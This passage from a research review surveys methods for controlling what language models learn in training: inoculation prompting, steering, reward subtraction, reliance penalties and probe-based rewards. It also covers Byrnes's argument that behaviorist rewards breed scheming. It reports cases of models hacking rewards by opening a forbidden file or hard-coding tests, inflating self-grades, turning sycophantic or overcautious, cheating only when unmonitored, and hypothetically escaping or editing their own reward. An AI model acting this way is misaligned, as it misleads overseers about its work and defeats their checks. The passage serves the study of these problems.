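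Contributions that add up exactly to a reward can also misdescribe how it arises. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models, networks that score answers by predicting human preferences. Each model's score is exactly the sum of contributions from its parts, but the size of a part's contribution did not predict how much the score changed when Nadaf altered that part's activity (average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03). This does not refute the per-concept account, because Nadaf tested parts of a network rather than concepts, but it is a good reason to test any such account by intervening.

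### Finding out what the data reward

Developers can remove a concept's credit only if they know which concept is getting it. Bhalla and colleagues looked for candidate concepts in Dolci, an open dataset in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of narrow features, and grouped features that tend to occur together. Then they checked which groups were more active in the preferred answers.

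Next they trained a model on about 260,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate grader. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed, but predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained only 58%. The analysis also showed that some preferred answers complied with harmful requests, and the model did refuse such requests less often after training.

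To test ways of changing which concept gets the credit, the researchers planted unwanted traits in 5% of the training data. The traits were cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality, overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins, which appeared in half of the model's answers to one set of test questions. All four methods described below reduced the traits, though by different amounts.

### Filtering the data

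The simplest method is to remove the examples or words that express a concept, so that the concept no longer distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. Removing individual words worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which are spread across a whole answer.

DPO on Dolci made the model use more bold type, emojis, tables, dashes and horizontal lines. Word-level filtering brought these back to about their earlier rates with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. But a filter aimed at one kind of formatting often reduced the others too, much as subtracting flattery also reduced politeness. Filters based on the autoencoder's narrow features had fewer side effects but removed less formatting overall.

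Filtering can also miss the source of a trait. Bhalla and colleagues removed examples of questionable fan fiction from Dolci, but training on the rest still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They found many more similar examples in the data for an earlier training stage, and suggest that other fiction in Dolci strengthened the habit because it was related to the fan fiction.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

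In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*. The training data contained only code, so the model must have learned something broader than how to write insecure code.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the model perceives bad intent in the examples and becomes more malicious in general. This explanation fits less well with a milder case they found, in which models trained to express unpopular but not malicious tastes, such as liking solos on an out-of-tune recorder, also became more misaligned.

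Adding good examples to the training data can hide misalignment from tests that use only ordinary questions, without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful, harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the researchers asked for the answers in a format that resembled the coding examples, 22% were misaligned.

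### Asking for the unwanted trait

*Inoculation prompting* keeps the bad examples but adds to each training prompt an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues tested this by training models on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals, though less reliably than after ordinary training. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to use capitals as well as it did with ordinary training.

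Bhalla and colleagues explain the effect with the per-concept formula. Suppose 31% of the training answers flatter the user and the starting model flatters 10% of the time. If the instruction alone raises the model's flattery to 31%, the model already fits the data, so training does not push it to flatter more. Without the instruction, it goes back to 10%. A weaker instruction that raises flattery only to 18% doubles the odds of flattery, and training must double them again to reach 31%. If the learned increase carries over fully to ordinary prompts, the model will flatter 18% of the time without any instruction.

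Inoculation also limited the spread of misconduct. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples of insecure code, the trained models still wrote insecure code but showed almost none of the broader misconduct. An instruction saying that the model writes code with subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention errors did not.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to reward hacking. They trained a model on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected result. When the training instructions asked for such programs, the model learned to cheat less than it did under ordinary training. With two of the four instructions, it solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. The examples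 presumably still taught it how to follow requests and write valid code.

The method can be sensitive to wording. In a test of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

These experiments had models imitate fixed examples. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in the reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its own models, where reward hacking can also cause emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompts, such as one that allows reward hacking on coding tasks, substantially reduced this misalignment. The same kind of cheating can therefore teach a model different general lessons, depending on whether the prompt allows it.

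### How far inoculation resembles blocking

An inoculation prompt works somewhat like the light in a blocking experiment, which already predicts the outcome, so the rat learns little about an added tone. Because the prompt already leads the model to answer in Spanish, training does less to make it speak Spanish in general. The analogy is limited, since the rat learns which cue predicts an outcome, while the model learns which answers to give.

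Tan and colleagues' experiment with invented facts fits the analogy well. They taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. An inoculation prompt that relied on such an association worked after this training but not before it. Similarly, Kamin's animals had to learn that the light predicted the shock before the light could block learning about the tone.

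If an animal has only partly learned what a light predicts, the light only partly blocks learning about a second cue. Weak inoculation prompts likewise tend to work less well. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt drew out the unwanted trait before training. In four of five cases, this strength correlated with how well the prompt later worked (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). In the fifth, none of the prompts made the Qwen 2 model cheat before training, yet they still inoculated it. The prompts may have made cheating slightly more likely without producing any visible cases, or the model may have learned to follow them early in training.

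*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that inoculation prompts often failed to draw out bad advice or broad misconduct, perhaps because the starting model refused harmful requests. Asking the model to play a villainous adviser drew out misconduct more effectively.

The analogy fails after training because a blocked tone has gained little value, while an inoculated model has learned the trait and can show it again when something resembles the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking answers that matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. When asked its name in the same unusual format as these answers, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But with that instruction back in the prompt, the successfully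 inoculated models answered "Hitler" almost every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back, so the risk depends heavily on the wording.

The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give false answers to trivia questions. When they later repeated the training prompt, 22% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had learned from another model's answers, compared with 12% if it had learned from its own. The danger may be smaller in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts. Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped, but neither change reliably removed the problem.

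Two other papers describe what brings an inoculated trait back. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained an invented word. Cues that resembled these prompts later raised a misalignment score from 0.21 to as much as 0.51, and reversing the instruction's meaning often didn't prevent this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a trait was more likely to return when a prompt put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and comes from two traits in one family of models.

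These cases may resemble Fraser and Janak's experiment more closely than they resemble blocking. The rats in that experiment learned that a cue led to food only when another cue came first, and the inoculated model seems to have learned that a trait applies only after a certain kind of prompt.

### Shifting internal activity during training

*Steering* induces the unwanted trait by changing the model's internal activity. Researchers first find a *concept direction*, a direction in that activity along which they can read or change the presence of a concept. They often compute it by averaging the activity over answers that show the trait and subtracting the average over answers that do not. During training, they add this direction to the model's activity, which pushes the model towards the trait they want it to avoid. They stop adding it when training ends.

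Steering during training works for the same reason as an inoculation prompt. If the push alone raises flattery from 10% to 31%, it supplies the whole fourfold increase in odds, so training doesn't have to change the model's ordinary behaviour. Steering has the advantage that researchers don't need to find words that draw out the trait, though they do need an accurate direction for it.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried steering in reverse, to strengthen a trait they wanted. Training on Dolci had made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the researchers tried to make it favour refusals. They first steered the model while it learned from the preferred answers, but afterwards the refusal direction had less effect on the model than before, as if training had counteracted the steering. It worked better to steer the model towards refusal while it learned from the rejected answers, some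 of which were refusals. The steering already accounted for those refusals, so training put less pressure on the model to avoid them.

### Subtracting a concept from the reward

The last of Bhalla and colleagues' four methods changes the reward itself:

r′ = r − λs

Here, s is a score for the unwanted concept, read from the model's internal activity, and λ sets how much of it to subtract. Reversing the sign rewards the concept instead. Because developers choose λ, they can push a trait further than the data alone would, whereas filtering the data can only remove what the model would have learned from it.

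This difference mattered for refusals. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Bhalla and colleagues could not get consistent improvements from inoculation prompting here. Changing the reward could also make a model steadily more playful, although its scores on other tests fell as λ rose.

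General sycophancy was much harder to change. The model was already sycophantic before training, and subtracting a sycophancy score only returned it to about its starting level. A larger λ reduced its accuracy without making it less sycophantic. Under the simple formula, subtracting twice the flattery term should have pushed flattery below its starting level. The formula may fail here because DPO only compares the two answers in each pair. If neither answer flatters the user, both get the same concept score, and the subtraction cancels out.

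The researchers also struggled with traits that appeared only in certain contexts. After DPO, the model praised users' speculations about physics too readily, invented more links to resources on sensitive topics, was more likely to write questionable fan fiction, and was better at recognising which test a question came from. The best intervention reduced all four traits on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable.

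### Expressing a concept and relying on it

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between *expressing* a concept, which means that it appears in the model's output or internal activity, and *relying* on it, which means that changing the concept would change the model's decision. A model that screens job applicants may register an applicant's gender but should not rely on it. A model that refuses a harmful request has to rely on recognising the harm but should not express harmful content in its answer.

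To reduce reliance, Fel and colleagues add a penalty during training. In the version that worked best for sycophancy, the penalty depends on

ν = (how steeply the decision score changes along the concept direction) × (how strongly the concept is active)

and the training algorithm tries to keep ν² small. Suppose a job applicant's score is 2 × experience + 0.5 × gender, and the internal signal for gender has a strength of 1. Then ν is 0.5 and ν² is 0.25. Training can bring the penalty to zero by reducing the weight of 0.5 to zero, while the model remains able to tell the applicant's gender.

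The researchers first tested reliance penalties on pictures of birds. In all 2,066 training pictures, land birds appeared in front of land and water birds in front of water, so the model could get every label right from either the bird or the background. After ordinary training, it was right only 52% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. With penalties on the background direction, accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 98%. The researchers found this direction by comparing pictures of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. These comparisons supplied the information missing from the training pictures, without rewards or labels for the kind of bird.

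#### Sycophancy that no single example teaches

Fel and colleagues then studied sycophancy in the language model Olmo 3. They asked it a multiple-choice question, told it that its answer was wrong, and counted how often it gave in. DPO made it give in much more often, even though another model classified fewer than 1% of the training examples as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones.

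A likely cause is how the developers built the pairs. Most preferred answers came from a large model and most rejected ones from a small model, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. The trained model may have learned this difference even from answers that seem to have nothing to do with sycophancy.

If so, filtering has little to remove. Taking out 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. Filtering, inoculation and subtracting a sycophancy score did about as well as training more slowly, which reduces the benefits of DPO along with the sycophancy. The reliance penalty kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO and preserved nearly all of the improvement on six other tests. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Steering worked moderately well. The penalty and steering may have worked better because they act directly on the changes training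 makes to the model, so they don't depend on finding sycophantic examples.

#### Reward hacking

Fel and colleagues used an expression penalty against reward hacking. A 9-billion-parameter model had to combine numbers to reach a target somewhere in a given range. A second file contained the target, but the model was instructed not to open it. Within ten updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%, and the model stopped solving any problems honestly.

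The researchers then subtracted an internal score for forbidden file access from the reward. The model almost stopped opening the file, and by the end of training it solved 96–98% of the problems without it. Subtracting a score based on a random direction did not help. Leaving out every attempt that opened the file worked in only one of three training runs.

The high rate of honest solutions is less impressive than it seems, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and the model could succeed by learning this pattern instead of opening the file. Training may only have shifted the credit from opening the file to guessing the lowest number, a shortcut the researchers minded less.

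A test with chess puzzles is better evidence of a broader change, because a forbidden file again held the solution but the lowest-number trick didn't help. None of the models had trained on these puzzles. Before training on the number game, the model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on the game, it opened the file in 99% and solved 1% honestly. Models trained with an internal score subtracted opened the file in at most 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% honestly.

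#### Harmful answers

In a third set of experiments, Fel and colleagues trained two language models using an internal score for harmfulness as the whole reward, apart from a constraint that kept each model close to its earlier behaviour. One model's tendency to refuse had been removed beforehand. On one set of harmful requests, an average harmfulness score fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 in both models. An earlier method, which trained the models directly against an internal detector, reduced it to 0.16 and 0.19.

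The models also became too cautious. They originally answered 98% of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, but only 80–86% afterwards. With much longer training, they began to write long moralising passages or repeat their refusals. Because the reward favoured low harmfulness scores, these responses met its criterion as well as useful answers did.

Training a model on an internal reading can also make that reading less reliable for checking the finished model. In most of Fel and colleagues' experiments, fitting a new reading to the trained model largely restored reliability.

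### Using a model's own uncertainty as a reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used readings of a model's internal activity to encourage accuracy. Checking every claim in a long answer takes a lot of work, but this activity often contains information about whether a claim is likely to be true. The researchers trained probes to read this information from Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model, using the verdicts of a larger model that could search the web.

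In this method, one probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates which are false. The model then keeps, withdraws or corrects each suspect claim. Two more probes estimate whether a withdrawal or correction solves the problem, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for those they rate highly. These two probes read a copy of the original model that training does not change. The reward also depends on whether the reply is readable and on topic, so the model can't earn a high reward with nonsense that scores well on the probes.

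The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of that reduction, 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, apparently because seeing them made the model more careful in the rest of the answer. Another 13 points came from the model correcting or withdrawing false claims. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made only 10% fewer false claims than the original. It still made about 63 claims per answer, roughly as many as before, so the improvement did not come from saying less.

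The original model also improved considerably without any reinforcement learning when the researchers added the probes and inserted its corrections, so the monitoring system produced much of the benefit. The system's main advantage over the larger, web-searching model was its lower cost. Calculating the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the larger model. The larger model also graded the final results, so any consistent errors in its grading would affect both the training and the test.

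### What credit says about ends

These experiments all measured what models do or which concepts their decisions rely on. Neither measurement shows whether a model has come to value a concept as an end in itself. Wolfe's chimpanzees relied on colour to pick the chips that bought more grapes, but they could have done this without caring about blue itself. Similarly, a model that checks its facts may only be using accuracy to obtain something else, or following a routine.

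The model that stopped opening the forbidden file might care about solving puzzles honestly, or it might have learned to avoid an action that used to lower its reward. To tell which, researchers would need a devaluation test like the one proposed for graders' approval, in which they convince the model that honest solutions no longer score better.

Burke and colleagues trained rats with two cues that came before equally good food but differed in what the rats could learn about them. A similar design could make such tests more informative in models. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same rewarded answers and inoculate only one against a trait. They could then stop the rewards, change what the models have learned about the trait's consequences, and compare how long each copy keeps pursuing the trait.

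## Proposals for AI reward functions modelled on the brain

Steve Byrnes expects the difference between valuing honesty and merely avoiding penalties to matter more as AI systems become more capable. He looks to the human brain for a kind of reward that could favour honesty itself.

### Lying and getting caught

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward function in AI research is behaviorist, including a grader that scores a language model's answers. If developers use one to punish lying, the agent is punished only when the grader detects a lie, so in practice it is punished for getting caught.

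Suppose each lie helps an agent with its task and earns 1 point, while the grader catches 80% of lies and deducts 5 points for each. A lie loses 3 points on average, so an agent that can't tell which lies the grader will catch learns not to lie. A more perceptive agent has one feature for lying and another for signs that the grader will notice. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the value of lying settles at +1 and the value of the signs at −5, so this agent lies whenever the signs are absent. If the grader caught 99% of lies, these final values would be the same, but undetected lies would be so rare that the agent might stop lying before it learned them.

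Byrnes expects a capable agent to generalise from small undetected offences to large ones. It might secretly send a copy of itself over the internet to gather money and power, because the copy could help it get almost anything it had learned to want through reward. It would pretend to cooperate until it had the chance to do this.

Developers could set traps in which the agent seems able to misbehave unobserved, and punish it if it does. Byrnes thinks this would mainly teach the agent to recognise traps. Similarly, a prisoner whom guards have caught several times will still walk out if a riot leaves the gate open and unguarded.

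Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion that overseers need not be perfect, only good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them. Byrnes answered that oversight can stop an agent from acting on a desire without removing the desire, just as parents can easily keep a child from going to space but not from wanting to. The example of the 99% grader partly supports Shah, because whether an agent acquires the desire depends on how often it gets away with lying and how well it can predict when it will.

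### How well language models fit the argument

Byrnes's argument is about a kind of agent that nobody has built yet, one that learns how the world works, imagines possible plans, chooses among them with a learned critic and keeps learning from reward. Such an agent can carry out an elaborate plan the first time it thinks of it, because the critic rates the plan before any reward arrives.

Shah pointed out that training rewards only what happens within a limited period, so it should encourage secret power-seeking only if that earns reward within the period. Byrnes replied that plans can cover much longer periods than past rewards did, and gave the example of a ten-year-old with a 30-year career plan. This reply works best for an agent that plans with a critic. A language model trained by policy gradient may have no critic once training ends, although it can still plan in its written reasoning.

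Byrnes accepts that training on human preferences has not made language models want to escape. Their abilities came mostly from pretraining, developers limit how far the later training can change them, and the reward covers only short periods. Training on tasks whose results can be checked automatically fits the argument better, and models trained that way have often lied and cheated. It should fit better still if it supplies more of a model's abilities and covers longer tasks. The honesty of the late version of o3 depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded, which is consistent with the first step of the argument but is not evidence of plans to escape.

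Researchers could test that first step now, building on a suggestion from the essay's discussion. They could train copies of a model on programming tasks in which a file sometimes reveals the hidden tests, and penalise them for using that file whenever a monitor is on. They would vary how often the monitor is on and how easily the models can tell whether it is on. If Byrnes is right, the models will learn to cheat only when the monitor is off, and will do the same with an unfamiliar kind of monitor. If frequent monitoring made them stop cheating even when they knew the monitor was off, that would support Shah's view.

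### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In Byrnes's account, human reward depends partly on what a person is thinking, so someone can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody will ever discover. *Reward Function Design* suggests that people may imagine how they look to others 10,000 times a day, and that each time they get a faint version of the reward that actual approval would bring. Someone who admires honest people can therefore feel proud of being honest even when alone.

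*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes how an AI system might be given such drives. The system would learn about people, for example by watching videos, and programmers would find and label its internal concepts of human emotions. Detectors for faces and speech would indicate when it was paying attention to a person. One part of its reward would depend on whether it believed people were happy, and another on how it believed people felt about the system itself. Byrnes includes the second part because an agent that cared only about people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin.

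Human social drives also produce cruelty, partly because an enemy's suffering can be rewarding. Byrnes would have the system treat everyone as a friend, but warns that leaving out an emotion might interfere with how it understands other people's feelings. The system could also fail to count some people as people, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) argues that for most of history people lived beside slaves with little compassion for them, and that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning. If so, copying inborn drives would not be enough.

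It is also unclear whether pride in honesty would last if an AI system could be certain of never getting caught. Byrnes admits to being honest partly because of a mental image of getting caught. But Byrnes also dislikes telling lies that would upset nobody and doesn't mind annoying people with opinions that seem correct, which suggests pride more than fear. Byrnes tentatively concludes that such pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the system acquires it in the right way. Rewarding the system directly for people's approval would probably teach it only to seem honest. Byrnes hopes instead that a built-in dislike of confusion could grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth.

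One person's introspection is weak evidence for such a plan. The social circuits the plan imitates are still hypothetical, and Byrnes knows of no complete model of human emotions that programmers could use to label the system's concepts. Making reward depend on an agent's thoughts also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Curiosity rewards depend on thoughts too, and Byrnes believes that they make an agent's aims harder to control.

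### How closely desires should follow the reward

An agent that keeps adjusting its desires to match its reward will tend to find errors in the reward. For example, if human feedback counts towards the reward, the agent could get more reward by kidnapping people's families to force them to give good feedback. Developers could stop the adjustment early, but *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that the agent's desires would then depend on what it happened to learn first.

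The lying agent illustrates both problems. Suppose its two features start at 0, the learning rate is 0.2, and developers stop training after one lie. If the grader catches that lie, the error is −4 and lying ends with a value of −0.8. If the grader misses it, the value is +0.2. Two otherwise identical agents can therefore end up with opposite values for lying, depending on whether the grader caught a single lie. If training continues until both agents have enough experience of both outcomes, both value lying at +1 and exploit the gaps in detection.

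Developers also cannot count on an agent to learn honesty before it learns loopholes. Byrnes thinks that "don't get caught misleading people" may be easier to learn than honesty, because people's annoyance is immediately visible.

Stopping also causes trouble later, because an agent's concepts change as it learns. An agent that values "human flourishing" would have to apply the idea to technologies not yet imagined. People can consult their own feelings about each new case, but an agent without human drives cannot, so it might extend the concept in ways people would find appalling. One commenter doubts this, because language models already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases.

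In 2025 Byrnes suggested blocking only some changes in some situations, as the brain may do when it learns about people only in their presence. Byrnes has since concluded that blocking changes produces phobias and excessive caution rather than kindness, which requires a reward that responds to the right thing, such as the belief that someone is happy. Byrnes now leans towards letting the learning continue and relying on the agent to protect the values it cares about.

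### The person who avoids the drug

People already protect their values in this way when they avoid an addictive drug, as Byrnes does with cigarettes. Suppose smoking has a value of −2 for such a person because it brings addiction to mind, but a cigarette would produce a reward of 10. Because the person chooses by the value, they don't smoke and never receive the reward that would change it. With a learning rate of 0.2, a single cigarette would raise the value to 0.4, and the person might well want another. Byrnes calls this kind of avoidance deliberate incomplete exploration.

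A person who refuses an addictive drug might only be predicting that addiction will bring less reward in the long run. We could test this by asking whether they would take a drug that was free, harmless and pleasant forever. If they would still refuse, they are not simply choosing the greatest expected reward.

A designer should welcome the same behaviour in an AI system only if the system's values are already good. Avoiding situations that would change its values could keep an agent that values honesty from learning to deceive, but it could also keep an agent that values power from being corrected. Correction may also come too late if the agent's first serious mistake is to escape or to edit its own reward function. Because an agent with either set of values could behave well in training, a designer has reason to discourage this self-protection until better tests exist. Intelligent agents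 need not always resist changes to their values, as people often welcome the ways their desires change with age.

Researchers could look for this behaviour in language models by training one to have a harmless preference, telling it that certain practice tasks will remove the preference, and letting it choose its tasks. If the model avoided those tasks but not equally difficult ones, it would probably be protecting the preference.

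### Modelling feelings and bodily states

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, argue that people's values are hard to infer from their behaviour, since different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same action. Asking people what they prefer doesn't solve the problem, because they often report their preferences badly. Sennesh and Ramstead conclude that an AI system should model how people's feelings arise and the bodily states behind them.

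They propose that feelings of good and bad evolved from *taxis*, the way simple animals steer towards food and away from danger. They develop the idea for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which does not associate cues with rewards over time, so its movements reflect present attractions and not forecasts. In simplified form, the worm's reward is

reward = rate of change of log γ

where γ is the local concentration of something attractive, weighted by the worm's bodily needs. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 1 to 2 gives as much reward as a rise from 10 to 20. A worm that sits still in rich food gets no reward. If it moves from a concentration of 1 to 2 and back, it gains 0.69 and then loses 0.69. While the worm's needs stay the same, this reward therefore works like a potential in reward shaping, and the worm cannot profit from going in circles.

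Sennesh and Ramstead acknowledge that human feelings also depend on learned associations and an understanding of other minds. They have not tested their proposal in an AI system. A system could also model feelings accurately without caring about them, as a skilled con artist does. The claim about inferring values is easier to test. Researchers could simulate animals with known needs and beliefs, then check whether a program identifies the needs better from movements and bodily signals together than from movements alone.

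### Reward as fallible evidence

Another proposal aims to make tampering with the reward pointless. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that use reward signals to learn a utility function, which measures how good each outcome is. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes that human brains treat reward as evidence about their own values, an idea close to de Font-Reaulx's evidentialism.

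An agent that treats reward as evidence should learn nothing from a signal it has rigged, just as a person should learn nothing from a wireheading button whose signal they know is false. Tampering therefore gains the agent nothing. This argument fails if the agent doesn't realise that it has corrupted the signal, or if it wants to hold flattering beliefs, so the approach may need a further safeguard. Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent's actions with a rule based on its beliefs, so that designers don't have to list every form of tampering.

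Experiments with self-grading show that a reward can easily go wrong when the learner controls it. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. They compared three reward schemes. In the first, an external measure supplied the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answers, but its grades did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

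The theory predicts inflated grades in the third scheme. If honest work earns at most 0.2 and a perfect self-grade always earns 1, each honest attempt sacrifices at least 0.8. One model's self-awarded reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 under external grading. (Accuracy here measured the overlap in wording with a reference summary, so even a good summary could score well below 1.)

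Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus average accuracy. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 when the grades counted and 0.55 when they didn't, so the models were overconfident even without an incentive to inflate their grades. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grades counted. The other model still solved 75% of the arithmetic problems while inflating its grades, so learning to cheat did not always replace learning the task.

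These results confirm the problem but do not test the proposed remedy. The training algorithm strengthened whatever preceded a high grade, and no part of the system could discount the grade as unreliable. The models may have learned only to write high numbers, without representing this as tampering with a measurement. When self-grades were the only reward, even a perfect reasoner could not have learned from them to write better summaries, because they carried no independent information about quality.

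To test the remedy, researchers could check a random tenth of the answers externally, train a separate estimator to predict the results from each answer and its self-grade, and use the estimator's predictions as the reward. Once every self-grade was 1, the grades would predict nothing, so the estimator should ignore them and inflating them should no longer increase the reward. But if the model could tell which answers the researchers would check, it might take care only with those, and the problem of getting caught would return. The model might also find errors in the estimator. Africa and Ting add that more capable models could inflate grades even when the grades don't affect the reward, for example to influence whether developers release them.

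### Reading a network without spoiling the reading

A reward that depends on a model's thoughts requires a way to read them, and training can make that reading unreliable. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception in its internal activity, the model may become more honest or learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes agrees with critics that straightforward training of this kind is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, unless the detectors become extremely reliable.

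Byrnes thinks that brains partly avoid the problem by training beliefs and desires separately, beliefs on what a person sees and hears and desires on reward. If the belief that a friend is suffering produces a penalty, the penalty does not directly erase the belief. In a language model, the same weights can support both beliefs and desires, so training on reward can change the activity that the detector reads.

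Byrnes concedes that even with this separation, if an agent happens to try a deceptive plan that the detector misses, reward will make it more likely to use that plan again. A commenter on *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* raised a similar objection, that an agent could learn to follow the rules except when it can fool the internal detector.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that this uncertainty is a reason to do the research. Some methods already try to protect the reading. The experiments on factual accuracy, for example, run their probes on an unchanging copy of the original model. To test Byrnes's idea more closely, researchers could let reward change only some of a model's weights and take the reading from parts that those changes do not affect. They could train a second copy against the same detector without this restriction,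 then test both copies on questions whose honest answers are already known. If the restricted copy gave fewer deceptive answers that the detector missed, and did equally well on its other tasks, the separation would have some experimental support. The hardest part may be choosing which weights reward can change, because nobody knows whether a language model's desires can be separated from its beliefs in this way.
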